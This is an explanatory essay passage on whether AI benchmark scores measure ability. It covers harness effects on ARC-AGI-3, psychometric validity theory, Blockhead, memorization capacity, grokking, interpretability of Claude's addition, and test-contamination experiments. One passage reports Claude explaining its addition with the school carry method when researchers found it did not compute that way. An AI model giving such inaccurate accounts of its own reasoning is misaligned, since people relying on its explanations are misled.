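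By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The setups differ in the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the harness with the higher score, though the harness supplied no solutions. It kept the model's earlier reasoning from one move to the next, whereas in the standard setup the model could keep only the notes it chose to write. Each score is therefore best read as a prediction about the model in that setup. In the December results that Faisal reports, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led in the standard setup with 81.2%, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with its own harness.

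ARC-AGI-3 also measures efficiency directly by counting the actions a player takes. ARC Prize first tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who finished it. With the harness that preserved its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in efficiency. However, the count covers only practice within the game, while Chollet's definition also takes into account what a system knew beforehand. A model that already knows a lot from training can learn a new game in few actions and still be an inefficient learner by his definition.

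ARC Prize doesn't regard these scores as proof of artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. A high score on the hidden games is good evidence of how a system will do on other games of the same kind, and weaker evidence of how it will do on open-ended work. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

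## Reasons the route might matter beyond prediction

On the predictive view, a test score is a forecast of how a system will do on other questions. People who set tests often want to claim more, for example that the test measures an ability or that someone deserves credit for a good mark. Both claims are partly about how the answers were produced, so they may give a reason to care about the route even when the forecast is right.

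### Whether the ability has to cause the score

Psychologists call a test valid if it measures what its users think it measures. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, set two conditions. The attribute the test is meant to measure must exist, and variations in it must cause variations in the results. An IQ test, for example, is valid for intelligence only if differences in intelligence cause differences in IQ scores.

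Borsboom's doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, explains why correlation isn't enough for measurement. The loudness of thunder may correlate perfectly with the intensity of the lightning, because both depend on the strength of the discharge and its distance. But recording the thunder does not measure the lightning. Similarly, height and weight correlate at about 0.80, but nobody would say that bathroom scales measure height.

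A leaked quiz shows how this account differs from the predictive view. System C has the answers to a quiz of twenty multiplication problems, along with the calculator from the opening example, which it uses only when an answer isn't on the list. C scores 100% on the quiz and would score 100% on new problems too, so the score correctly predicts its performance. But C's ability to multiply did nothing to produce the score, which would still be 100% if the calculator were broken.

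Strictly, Borsboom's conditions apply to differences between test-takers, not to a single system's score. Among systems that all have the list, differences in their ability to multiply don't affect their quiz scores, so the quiz doesn't measure multiplication in that group. It may still measure multiplication among systems that have never seen the list.

Someone who holds the predictive view can say that C's score gave a correct forecast, but shouldn't rely on the score after learning about the list. A system with the list and no calculator would also score 100%, so the score is no evidence that C can multiply, and the forecast is correct only by luck. On both views, therefore, a well-informed tester should disregard the score.

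They disagree about a case in which the forecast's accuracy is no coincidence. Suppose a hundred models have all seen a benchmark in training and answer it entirely from memory. The models with more training recall more of the answers and are also better at working out fresh items. A model that scores 60% on the benchmark gets 60% of fresh items right, and one that scores 90% gets 90%. The scores are then good evidence of how each model will do on fresh items. On the causal account they still don't measure the ability to work out answers, because training produced both the scores and the ability, rather than the ability producing the scores.

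A defender of the causal account has to accept that these scores predict as well as a real measurement would. Those who hold the predictive view must either give up the distinction between measuring an ability and measuring something correlated with it, or say that the distinction has no importance of its own. The distinction matters in practice because a developer could break the correlation by drilling a weak model on the benchmark, but this only makes the route important for prediction. Borsboom's account implies that the scores would not be measurements even if nobody ever broke the correlation.

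Borsboom also argues that prediction and measurement call for different tests. Someone who wants to measure extraversion will choose questions whose answers tend to go together, because one attribute should affect them all. Someone who wants to predict who will join in group discussions should choose questions that each add new information, and the answers to these will probably depend on several attributes. This shows that the two aims differ, but a tester who only needs predictions may still be missing nothing.

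### Partial leaks and the existence of abilities

The causal account is less helpful when a model has stored only some of the answers. Borsboom gives the example of judging the genetic quality of grass seed by the height of the grass. If a gardener has just mown half the lawn, the height also depends on the mowing, but the test is still valid because differences in the seed still affect the height. Validity in this sense is all or nothing, and how well a test measures an attribute is a separate question.

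System B, which had stored seven-eighths of its test, is like the half-mown lawn. If B's success rate on the other items rose from 20% to 90%, its score would rise only from 90% to 98.75%. The test remains valid on Borsboom's account because ability still affects the score, but a gain of 70 percentage points on those items adds less than 9 points to the total. Testers need to know about this loss of sensitivity, and they can't learn of it from being told that the test is valid.

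Another difficulty is the condition that the attribute must exist. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that claims of this kind are hard to defend for language models. It favors an older account, in which a test is valid if its scores relate to scores on other tests as a theory of the attributes predicts. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) also relies on relations between scores. For example, mathematics benchmarks should correlate more strongly with one another than with tests of other things. Borsboom accepts that correlations can be useful evidence but denies that they make a test valid. Leaks are one reason for caution, because scores on two mathematics benchmarks could rise together only because the same models had seen both.

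Borsboom requires little for an attribute to exist, though. He considers rating the aggression of Donald Duck and Mickey Mouse from five minutes of film chosen at random. The attribute is each character's aggression across all the film, and differences in it lead to differences in the sample. By the same reasoning, the attribute behind a benchmark could be the share of the whole domain that a model would get right. A random sample of fresh items would then measure it, and the causal account would come very close to the predictive view.

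But it is odd to say that a system gets these twenty products right because of the share of all products it would get right, since the twenty are part of that total. The cause is whatever process produces the answers, so defenders of the causal account have to say something about that process to keep their account distinct. Borsboom and colleagues want validation research to do this by studying how an attribute affects test scores instead of how it relates to other attributes.

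### Validity as a property of interpretations

Many validity theorists think validity applies to what people conclude from a score, so they would not ask whether C's quiz itself is valid. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, holds that validity belongs to the meaning of test scores, not to the test. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* credits Michael Kane with refining this approach, which examines the evidence and assumptions that link a score to its interpretation and use.

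Messick uses the term "construct-irrelevant easiness" for cases where some people find a test easy for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. A reader may already know the passage in a comprehension test, or a musician may have practiced the piece set for sight-reading. Their scores are then higher than their ability warrants. C is unusual because it would have scored 100% without the list.

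On this approach, the same score can support one conclusion but not another. The hundred models' scores support the conclusion that one model will do better than another on fresh items, but not that it worked out more of the benchmark answers. Messick would still want to look inside the systems, since he suggests that studying the processes behind people's responses may provide the most illuminating evidence.

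Borsboom objects that an interpretation can be valid when the test isn't. He imagines a "number test" in which people simply write down a number between 70 and 130. The evidence strongly supports the interpretation that the results measure no psychological attribute, so that interpretation is valid, but the test is obviously not a valid measure of anything interesting. He adds that if the theory covers only interpretations of the form "this test measures that attribute", then calling one valid just means that it is true.

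The objection is a good reason not to call every well-supported conclusion "valid". But benchmark users often need to know which conclusions they can draw from a benchmark, and Messick's approach is more practical for that than a single judgment of whether the test is valid.

### The road to Larissa

Plato raised a similar problem in the *Meno*. He asked why knowledge is better than true opinion, since a traveler with only a true opinion about the road to Larissa will still get there. He answered that true opinions tend to run away, like the lifelike statues of Daedalus, which people had to tie down. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge*, this means that a traveler who knows the way is less likely to lose confidence if the road at first seems to lead in the wrong direction.

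The problem is especially serious for reliabilism, which says, roughly, that knowledge is true belief produced by a reliable process. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski compares such a process to an espresso machine. A good cup of espresso is no better for having come from a reliable machine, and a true belief likewise seems no better for having come from a reliable source. Philosophers call this the swamping problem, because the value of truth seems to swamp the value of reliability.

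Goldman and Olsson (2009), in *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge*, reply that reliability makes further true beliefs more likely. They imagine a driver who relies on a navigation system at two forks on the way to Larissa. In one version the system is reliable, and in the other it is unreliable but happens to be right at the first fork. If the reliable system is right 95% of the time and the unreliable one picks a direction at random, the driver's chance of correct advice at the second fork is 95% with the reliable system and 50% with the unreliable one.

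This has the same form as the predictive view. The advice at the first fork is like a correct answer on a test, and the second fork is like a new question. In both cases, the route matters because of what it implies about later answers.

Goldman and Olsson say the extra value depends on four conditions: people usually face the same type of problem more than once, they still have the method available, they use it again if it seemed to work, and a method that is reliable in one situation tends to be reliable in similar ones. Kvanvig (2010), in *The Swamping Problem Redux*, objects that the value then depends on how the future happens to go, not on the nature of knowledge. At the last fork, for instance, knowing the way has no advantage of this kind over a lucky guess.

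Goldman and Olsson accept that knowledge is sometimes no more valuable than true belief. They compare the claim that knowledge is better to the claim that birds fly, which people accept even though birds covered in oil can't. The predictive view likewise implies that the route sometimes doesn't matter.

A second objection is more serious. Suppose the driver has a reliable navigation system but leaves it off at the first fork and guesses correctly. The driver didn't know the way, but with the system on at the second fork, the chance of correct advice is 95%, the same as if the driver had used it all along. Goldman and Olsson have therefore explained why it is good to have a reliable method, but not why it matters whether a particular belief came from it. C is like this driver, because it has a reliable method and didn't use it.

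They also offer a second explanation, which Goldman prefers. People may at first value reliable processes only because they produce true beliefs, and later value them for their own sake. Something similar may have happened with good motives, which people admire even when no good action follows. This doesn't happen with everything useful, since most people wouldn't think headache relief was better because it came from an aspirin.

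Goldman and Olsson notice that this explanation would also give extra value to a true belief that came after a reliable process but didn't result from it. They reply that people consider causes when they judge value, and give a good action more credit if a good motive caused it than if the motive was merely present beforehand. They admit this reply is "fairly ad hoc".

If the second explanation is right, people might object to stored answers because they have come to value working things out, even when it no longer helps to predict anything. That would explain the attitude without showing whether it is justified. Many attitudes that people are happy to keep, such as admiration for good motives, may have begun the same way.

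### Success through ability

The philosopher Ernest Sosa puts more weight on how a success comes about. As Goldman and Olsson describe his view, people want to reach the truth through their own performance, not by luck. He compares an archer who hits the target through skill with one who hits it only because of a lucky gust of wind. Only the first archer deserves credit. Wayne Riggs makes the same point with two people who own Olympic gold medals. Maude won hers at the Games, while Martin found his while walking in the woods.

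C is like a skilled archer who walks up to the target and pushes the arrow in by hand. The archer has the skill, but it doesn't explain how the arrow got there. On Sosa's view, C would deserve no credit as a multiplier for its twenty answers. This judgment applies only to those answers, since C can still multiply, as anyone can confirm by giving it a new pair of numbers. Sosa's view therefore gives a reason to care how a success came about, but it doesn't show that a system needs a particular route to have a competence.

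Goldman and Olsson argue that the quality of a performance can't be all that separates knowledge from true belief. They use an example from Edmund Gettier, in which Smith has good evidence that Jones owns a Ford and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones has no Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith reasoned just as well as he would have if Jones had owned a Ford, but he would have had knowledge only if Jones had owned one. Sosa could answer that credit requires the reasoning to explain why the belief is true, not merely to be good. This would make the link between ability and success essential, as it is in the causal account of measurement.

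The right route also depends on which ability a question is supposed to test, so an examiner has to decide that before giving credit for an answer. A geography question about the capital of Austria tests memory, so a pupil who recalls that it is Vienna deserves full credit. Recalling the answer to 13 × 13 deserves less credit in a test of long multiplication.

Another proposal is that understanding is what matters. *The value of knowledge* (Greco, 2021) describes Duncan Pritchard's view that understanding is especially valuable because it is a genuine intellectual achievement and knowledge is not. This would explain why a recited answer seems inferior even when the speaker knows it is correct. But further questions usually reveal a lack of understanding, so the predictive view can count understanding as one of the things a score should predict.

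### Choosing the domain

The predictive view depends on a stated domain, because a system can generalize well over one range of questions and badly over another. Leap years are an example. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a century year must be divisible by 400. One program uses the full rule. Another checks only for divisibility by 4. A third has a list of the 49 leap years from 1904 to 2096 and answers "no" for every other year.

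| Domain | Full rule | Divisible by 4 | Stored list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1901–2099 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1901–2100 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |
| 1901–2200 | 100% | 99.3% | 92% |

All three programs give correct answers through 2099. If the test also includes 2100, the list does better than the short rule, because 2100 is not a leap year and isn't on the list. If the test runs for another century, the short rule does better. Which of the two generalizes better therefore depends on the range of years the tester chooses.

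A tester doesn't always need a theory of how the programs work to choose the domain. A company that needs dates up to 2099 can set the domain to those dates, and any of the three programs will do. Someone who wants to test the leap-year rule itself can take the domain from the definition of a leap year, which covers every later year too.

Anyone who rejects a domain because it happens to suit a particular system is relying on a theory of the route. A critic might say that "years up to 2099" is an artificial domain and that a program that used the rule could continue past it. That may well be true, but the critic is now using the domain to separate rules from lists. If that is why the domain has to be wide, a poor score over it can't also be independent evidence that the list uses the wrong route. Goldman and Olsson face a similar difficulty, since their answer relies on further beliefs "of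 a similar kind", and people can disagree about which kinds are similar.

The problem is harder for conversation, because no definition determines how long a speaker should be able to continue. Block points out, in defending his machine's one-hour limit, that anyone who credits people with an unlimited capacity to converse has to separate language from other mental mechanisms. He adds that this may not be possible, because memory and language processing could be too closely connected.

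Block argues that assuming only that people never die of natural causes may not avoid this problem. If the brain cannot erase old information, people might still run out of memory and become senile within two hundred years, yet they would have been intelligent until then. He also imagines a lookup-table machine whose conversations run for a thousand years and then return to the beginning. If people could remember only two hundred years of conversation, the machine might do as well as they could for as long as the test lasted.

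The calculator and the large multiplication table raise the same issue. With more memory, the calculator could multiply longer numbers, but the table could do so only if somebody filled the extra memory with more products. Most people would say that the memory removed a limit on the calculator, whereas the new entries gave the table a new ability. This distinction is reasonable, but drawing it requires knowing how each system works. Someone who holds the predictive view can avoid it by considering only a finite domain that people actually need, but then can't claim that either system has a competence beyond that domain.

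### Facts about tests and the meaning of words

Some of these disagreements concern facts that testers could discover. They could test whether a benchmark score would fall if a model lost the ability to work out answers, how closely scores match performance on fresh items, and whether that match survives a change in training. Defenders of the causal account and of the predictive view should accept the same results.

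In the case of the hundred models, both sides already know all of these facts, so their disagreement about whether the benchmark measures ability looks like a disagreement about the word "measures". Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh show in *Validity and Truth* how the answer to such a question can depend on what that word means. On one theory, measurement requires numbers that preserve the observed relations between people, so IQ scores measure nothing, because two people with different patterns of answers can get the same score. On another, every test measures a person's expected score on that test, so every test is valid for something. They conclude that whether IQ scores really measure intelligence is not a purely factual question. Borsboom withdraws that conclusion in his thesis in favor of the causal account, but someone who accepts every causal claim about the hundred models can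 still use "measures" more loosely.

The disagreement about credit has practical consequences. An examiner has to decide whether a pupil who found the answer key should keep the mark, even if the pupil could have passed without it, and the decision depends on what the examination is meant to reward.

Block and the behaviorist agree about every answer the table machine would give and how it finds them, so no further test could settle whether it is competent. Block would deny that they only use "competent" or "intelligent" differently, because he thinks "intelligent" may be a natural-kind word like "gold". If he is right, the question has a factual answer, but the answer would have to come from a theory of what thinking is.

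## How language models combine stored answers with computation

Block tells his readers how his machine finds its replies, but nobody knows in advance how a language model produces its answers. Its developers choose a design and a training procedure, and training sets the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. Researchers therefore have to run experiments to find out how much of an answer the model stored and how much it computed.

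### Blockhead as a starting assumption

Millière and Buckner suggest starting from the assumption that a language model is a Blockhead, then looking for evidence against it. Comparative psychologists similarly try to explain an animal's behavior by reflexes or conditioning before they credit it with anything more. The assumption is worth taking seriously because GPT-4 probably learned from trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), including a great many questions with their answers. Neural networks can also memorize millions of examples with randomly assigned labels, where there is no rule to learn. Millière and Buckner still reject the assumption, because models can also blend patterns from their training data into new text. They point out that empiricist philosophers have long thought flexible copying from experience could be a basis for intelligence.

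Yetman examines the stronger claim that models are only lookup tables. A lookup table should fail on inputs it doesn't contain, so the best tests use questions whose answers could not have been in the training data.

One such test used a small model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", with no rules and no description of the board. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, use this test to answer the objection that models only memorize. Every game of Othello starts with one of four moves. Researchers removed all the training games that began with one of these, retrained the model and tested it on games with all four openings. By Yetman's account, 99.98% of its moves were legal, compared with 99.99% after training on the full set. If a quarter of the test games began with the omitted opening, the model's error rate on those games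 was below 0.1%, even if it made all its mistakes in them. Researchers could also read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity, with an error rate of 1.7%.

The other test Yetman describes used a model already trained on general text. The prompt paired sixty colors from one part of the spectrum with their numerical codes, and the model then had to name colors from another part. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34% of the time. Because the model might have seen these codes in training, the researchers also rotated the whole color space, which changed every code but kept the relations between colors. The model then scored 36%, compared with 13% when they shuffled the codes at random. This is evidence that the model did more than retrieve stored answers, although it still missed about two-thirds of the colors, partly because only the exact name counted.

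A defender of the lookup view can reply that the table is fuzzy, so it groups similar inputs and returns the answer for the closest group. Yetman's example is a translation table that contains "kitten" but not "kitty". Given "kitty", it compares the pairs of letters in each word, finds that "kitten" is the best match and prints *chaton*. Like nearest-neighbor prediction, this method stores examples and still generalizes. Yetman answers that the groups are learned representations of the input, so a fuzzy table is one way of using representations rather than an alternative to using them. That seems right, but it also means that we can't tell from successful generalization how much a model relies on stored examples.

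Yetman accepts that models sometimes look up answers and that their behavior alone can't show when they do. Similarly, a driver who reaches an unfamiliar school may have used a map, tried every street or happened to get there by habitually turning right.

### How much a model can store

One way to test the comparison with Blockhead is to measure how much a model can store. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on strings of 64 tokens, with each token chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities. Specifying one token takes 11 bits, so each string contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Random strings have no pattern, so a model can predict them only by storing them. The researchers calculated how many bits it would take to write out each string with the trained model's help. If a string took 200 bits, for example, the model had stored the other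 504.

The models had 100,000 to 20 million parameters. Each model stored more as the number of strings grew, up to a ceiling of about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters held about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 36,000 complete strings. Doubling the size of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits weren't used for storage.

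Other methods give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, which came from training models on invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a capacity of about 0.8 bits per parameter for its models when they memorize random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2 bits per parameter for an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers add to a finished model, on the model Qwen2.5-1.5B. This is a lower bound, partly because the measure doesn't count strings that the adapter has only partly learned.

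Even at the highest of these figures, a language model could not hold a complete table. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 training tokens. By Shieber's formula, a complete conversation table of that size would cover about two seconds of conversation. A table a hundred times as large would add less than half a second.

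A benchmark, however, needs very little storage. A thousand questions of 500 characters each, at Shieber's rate of one bit per character, come to 500,000 bits, less than one part in 50,000 of that model's capacity. The limit on storage therefore shows that the model isn't Blockhead, but the model could still have stored a particular test.

Real text has patterns, so a model can learn from it without storing every passage. When Morris and colleagues trained models on web text, the models stored individual passages until the training set exceeded their capacity, and only then began to generalize. One theory is that a model with no room left has to share information between examples.

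These experiments also show that a model can reproduce a passage without having stored it. Morris and colleagues removed duplicates from the text and gave the models the start of each passage. With a large enough training set, the models completed unseen passages about as often as passages from training, so they must have been predicting most of the endings from general patterns. Similarly, a model that prints the 31 digits of 2¹⁰⁰ may have worked them out. Ordinary training data contain duplicates, though, and Yetman cites evidence that models are more likely to memorize text that appears often. A famous test question is therefore more likely to be stored than an average sentence from the web.

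### A network that replaced its stored answers

The change from storage to computation is easiest to see in a network much smaller than a language model. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. Most language models are larger networks of the same kind. Adding modulo 113 is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 is one full turn plus 37. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs (113 × 113) and kept the rest to test it on pairs it had not seen.

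The network soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did badly on the others. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the fresh pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking. Nanda and colleagues worked out the method that the network had learned:

1. It turns each number into a position on a circle. The number *a* gets the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. The network represents the angle by its sine and cosine.
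2. It adds the two angles by using the school identities cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb* and sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*.
3. For each possible answer *c*, it calculates cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which equals 1 if *c* is correct.
4. It does this for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds the results and picks the answer with the highest total.

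A single frequency can leave wrong answers almost tied with the right one. If the network used only *k* = 1 for 100 + 50, the correct answer, 37, would score 1, but 36 and 38 would each score 0.998. With the five frequencies weighted equally, 37 would score 5, while 36 and 38 would each score about −2.

To check this account, the researchers removed frequencies from the network's output. Removing any of the five made its predictions much worse, while removing all the others made them slightly better. They then applied similar tests to earlier stages of training and found three phases:

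- **Memorization (up to pass 1,400).** The network learned the training pairs without using the five frequencies.
- **Circuit formation (passes 1,400 to 9,400).** The circular method gradually took over on the training pairs, so removing the five frequencies did more and more harm. The network still did badly on fresh pairs.
- **Cleanup (passes 9,400 to 14,000).** The network lost its stored answers, and its accuracy on fresh pairs jumped.

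Training included weight decay, which continually pushes the weights toward zero. This favored the circular method, which needs smaller weights than memorization does. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the networks never switched from memorization to the circular method.

McDermott imagined a compiler that turns a program into a table without changing any of its answers. Here training did roughly the reverse. The network kept answering the training pairs correctly while its method changed, so testing only those pairs would not have revealed the change. The final method still uses a small table, in which the network looks up sines and cosines for each of the 113 numbers. It then computes the sums from these entries instead of storing answers for all 12,769 pairs.

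Goldstein and Levinstein also cite this study in their reply to the memorization objection, and Millière and Buckner use it as a case study in how networks learn algorithms. The study shows that such a network can replace stored answers with a general method. But this network was trained only on modular addition, repeated thousands of times, so the study is weak evidence about ChatGPT. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings can lead to a different method even on the same task.

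### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's researchers have since traced addition in a full language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their 2025 account, on the research site Transformer Circuits Thread, describes the model's features, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to a recognizable property, such as a number ending in 9. To add 36 and 59, the model follows two paths at once:

- On one path it estimates the size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92.
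- On the other it finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

Together these give 95. The researchers call the features in the middle of each path "lookup table" features because they go straight from a property of the two numbers to a property of the sum. Like most people, the model has memorized that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5.

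The model uses the same entry for more than written sums. For instance, it can predict 1995 as the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model can also use a stored sum as an intermediate step, as in (4 + 5) × 3, where it uses the 9 from the first sum to reach 27.

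Claude calculates sums by combining things it has looked up, so it is misleading to ask whether it looks them up or calculates them. A table of every sum from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 would need 10,000 entries, whereas a table of 100 digit pairs is enough to give the last digit of any sum. Levesque's Book B also combines a table of single-digit sums with rules, and he counted it as a way of adding. It is unclear whether such a mixture has "richness" of processing in Block's sense.

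The model's explanation doesn't reveal how it reached the answer. When asked how it got 95, Claude described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the researchers found no sign that it had done this. They explain that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a different process. They don't yet know exactly how the model recognizes that a citation calls for addition.

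### Removing the weights used for recitation

If a model kept its stored text apart from its methods, researchers could delete the text and see what the model could still do. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, 2025) tried something close to this on the 7-billion-parameter and 1-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, a language model with public training data.

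The researchers measured how much the model's errors increase when its weights shift in different directions. Some shifts cause errors on many kinds of text, which suggests that these texts depend on the same mechanism. Others badly affect a few memorized passages but have little effect on average. They removed the directions with little average effect from three layers of the larger model.

The edit reduced the share of a set of memorized training passages that this model could reproduce word for word from 99.9% to 3.4%. For a set of historical quotations, the share fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The researchers then compared the model's accuracy on other tasks before and after the edit.

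| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text provided | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The edit made the model worse at arithmetic. In one problem, three cities have 20, 80 and 160 sheep, and the model has to find the total. The edited model worked through the problem in exactly the same words as the original, but at the last step it gave 220 instead of 260.

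Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have memorized arithmetic problems, or it may calculate with specialized parts that the edit also damaged. The experiment can't distinguish between these. Claude's way of adding suggests that both could be partly true, since damage to a few table-like features could spoil a sum without affecting the plan for solving the problem. But OLMo-2 is a different model and may add differently.

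The edit hurt the model's recall of rare facts more than its recall of common ones. Accuracy on countries' largest cities changed little, while accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78%. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, so it removed more than memorized material.

A model can also store a sentence without being able to use the information in it. In *Memorization ≠ Understanding*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) further trained ten models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 5,000 descriptions of 500 invented facts. One description said that the film director Paxton had presented a new movie concept to the producer Helen and the actor Blake. Given the start of each description, the models completed 76–87% of them exactly. But they gave exact answers to only 10–24% of questions such as, in effect, which director had presented the concept to Helen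 and Blake. Training on some of the questions raised this to 16–31% on the rest.

The experiment by Ma and colleagues shows that a model's ability to recite a sentence is poor evidence that it can answer questions about that sentence. It doesn't support their broader conclusion that current models rely mainly on superficial memorization, because the models were fairly small and learned the facts from only five passes through a narrow set of sentences. OLMo-2 also did well at answering questions about a text in its prompt, even after the edit.

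### Proofs that no one had found before

If nobody has solved a problem, a model can't have stored the solution. OpenAI (2026) reports in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that in October 2026 its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The company published the proof that month with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The result also implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room a needle needs to turn around, and mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

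The proof can't have been in the training data, because it didn't exist yet. Merullo and colleagues had already written that models' success on new problems is strong evidence against the idea that strict memorization explains everything they do. This proof is a particularly clear case. The models may well have recalled known theorems and techniques, as a mathematician would, but they couldn't have recalled how to combine them into this proof. A fuzzy table doesn't explain it either, because the closest stored proof would prove something else.

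However, the proof doesn't show how a model answers any particular benchmark question. Someone who can derive the formula for solving quadratic equations may still recite it from memory. Similarly, a model that could work out an answer may retrieve it instead if the question was in its training data. Evidence that a model has stored an answer doesn't show that it couldn't have worked it out, either. Researchers can trace a model's internal activity to find out how it answered one question, as Anthropic's researchers did for 36 + 59, but they need access to its weights. They may find that the model used a mixture of recall and calculation.

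## What happens to a score when test items enter the training data

A released model's score doesn't show how much the model benefited from having seen the test. Finding out would require comparing it with the same model trained without the test, which developers rarely make. Researchers have therefore made the comparison themselves by planting test questions in training data.

### How to plant a test

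In the simplest design, researchers train one model on ordinary text and another on the same text with a copy of the test mixed in. They keep everything else the same, including model size and the amount of training, so any difference in score beyond chance variation comes from the added copy. Training more models with ten or a hundred copies shows how the effect changes with repetition.

This takes a lot of compute because each number of repetitions needs its own model. A design that takes less compute uses a single model and plants some questions four times, some 144 times and some never. It works only if seeing one question doesn't help the model answer another. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) used this design in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* and found near-duplicates in common benchmarks, such as two questions about how to close a cabinet. After removing these,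 they found that the planted questions gave the model almost no help with the others. A model that scored over 97% on heavily repeated questions got 42.2% on questions it had never seen, compared with 41.9% for a model that had seen none of the test.

### Up to 3,162 copies of a mathematics test

Most of these experiments have used multiple-choice tests, where a model only has to assign the right option a higher probability than the wrong ones. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, January 2026) applied the matched design to MATH, a test that requires written solutions. MATH has 5,000 competition problems, which come to about 1.4 million tokens with their worked solutions.

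The researchers trained models with the Qwen 3 design from scratch in five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters. Each model got 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for making the best use of a fixed amount of computing. The researchers replaced some of the web text with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test, keeping the total amount of text the same. For the largest model, one copy made up about 0.02% of the training text, 100 copies 2%, and 3,162 copies 64%.

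With up to ten copies, the models solved almost none of the problems, just like the uncontaminated models. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to nearly 100%. Larger models gained more from any given number of copies, even though each copy was a smaller share of their training text.

The models were reproducing memorized answers. When the researchers reworded the problems but kept the numbers, no model they tested scored above 0.04%, and every model scored zero when only the numbers were changed.

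Adding fewer copies of the test to the training data still had an effect, though the scores didn't show it. The researchers also measured loss, which is lower when a model assigns the reference solutions a higher probability. They fitted a curve to the losses of the uncontaminated models and extended it to unlimited computing power, where it levelled off at 3.594, equivalent to a typical probability of about 1 in 36 for each correct token. Almost every model trained on even one copy of the test had a lower loss than this. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that including one copy can reduce loss more than unlimited computing power on clean text. But they estimated the limit from five small models and one collection of web text, so it is a weak guide to what a much larger model could learn without contamination.

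### Why temperature and length expose recitation

A language model writes one token at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how it chooses each one. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token. At 1 it picks each token with the probability it assigned to that token, and higher temperatures make unlikely tokens more common.

Suppose a model has stored a solution and at each step gives the correct next token a probability of 99%, with a single wrong token at 1%. Its chance of reciting the whole solution depends on both the temperature and the length:

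| Temperature | Chance of the correct next token | Chance of reciting 100 tokens | Chance of reciting 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 99.99% | 99% | 96% |
| 1 | 99% | 37% | 2% |
| 1.5 | 95.5% | 1% | 1 in 86 million |

Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar pattern. Scores barely changed up to a temperature of 0.56. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, but roughly halved those of models trained on ten copies or fewer. For the largest model trained on 316 copies, the same change reduced accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

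In practice, a model usually becomes more certain as it goes along. The researchers found that the average loss at token *t* was close to *E* + *At*^(−α) for most models. Adding this up over a solution of *T* tokens gives the approximate chance of reciting all of it:

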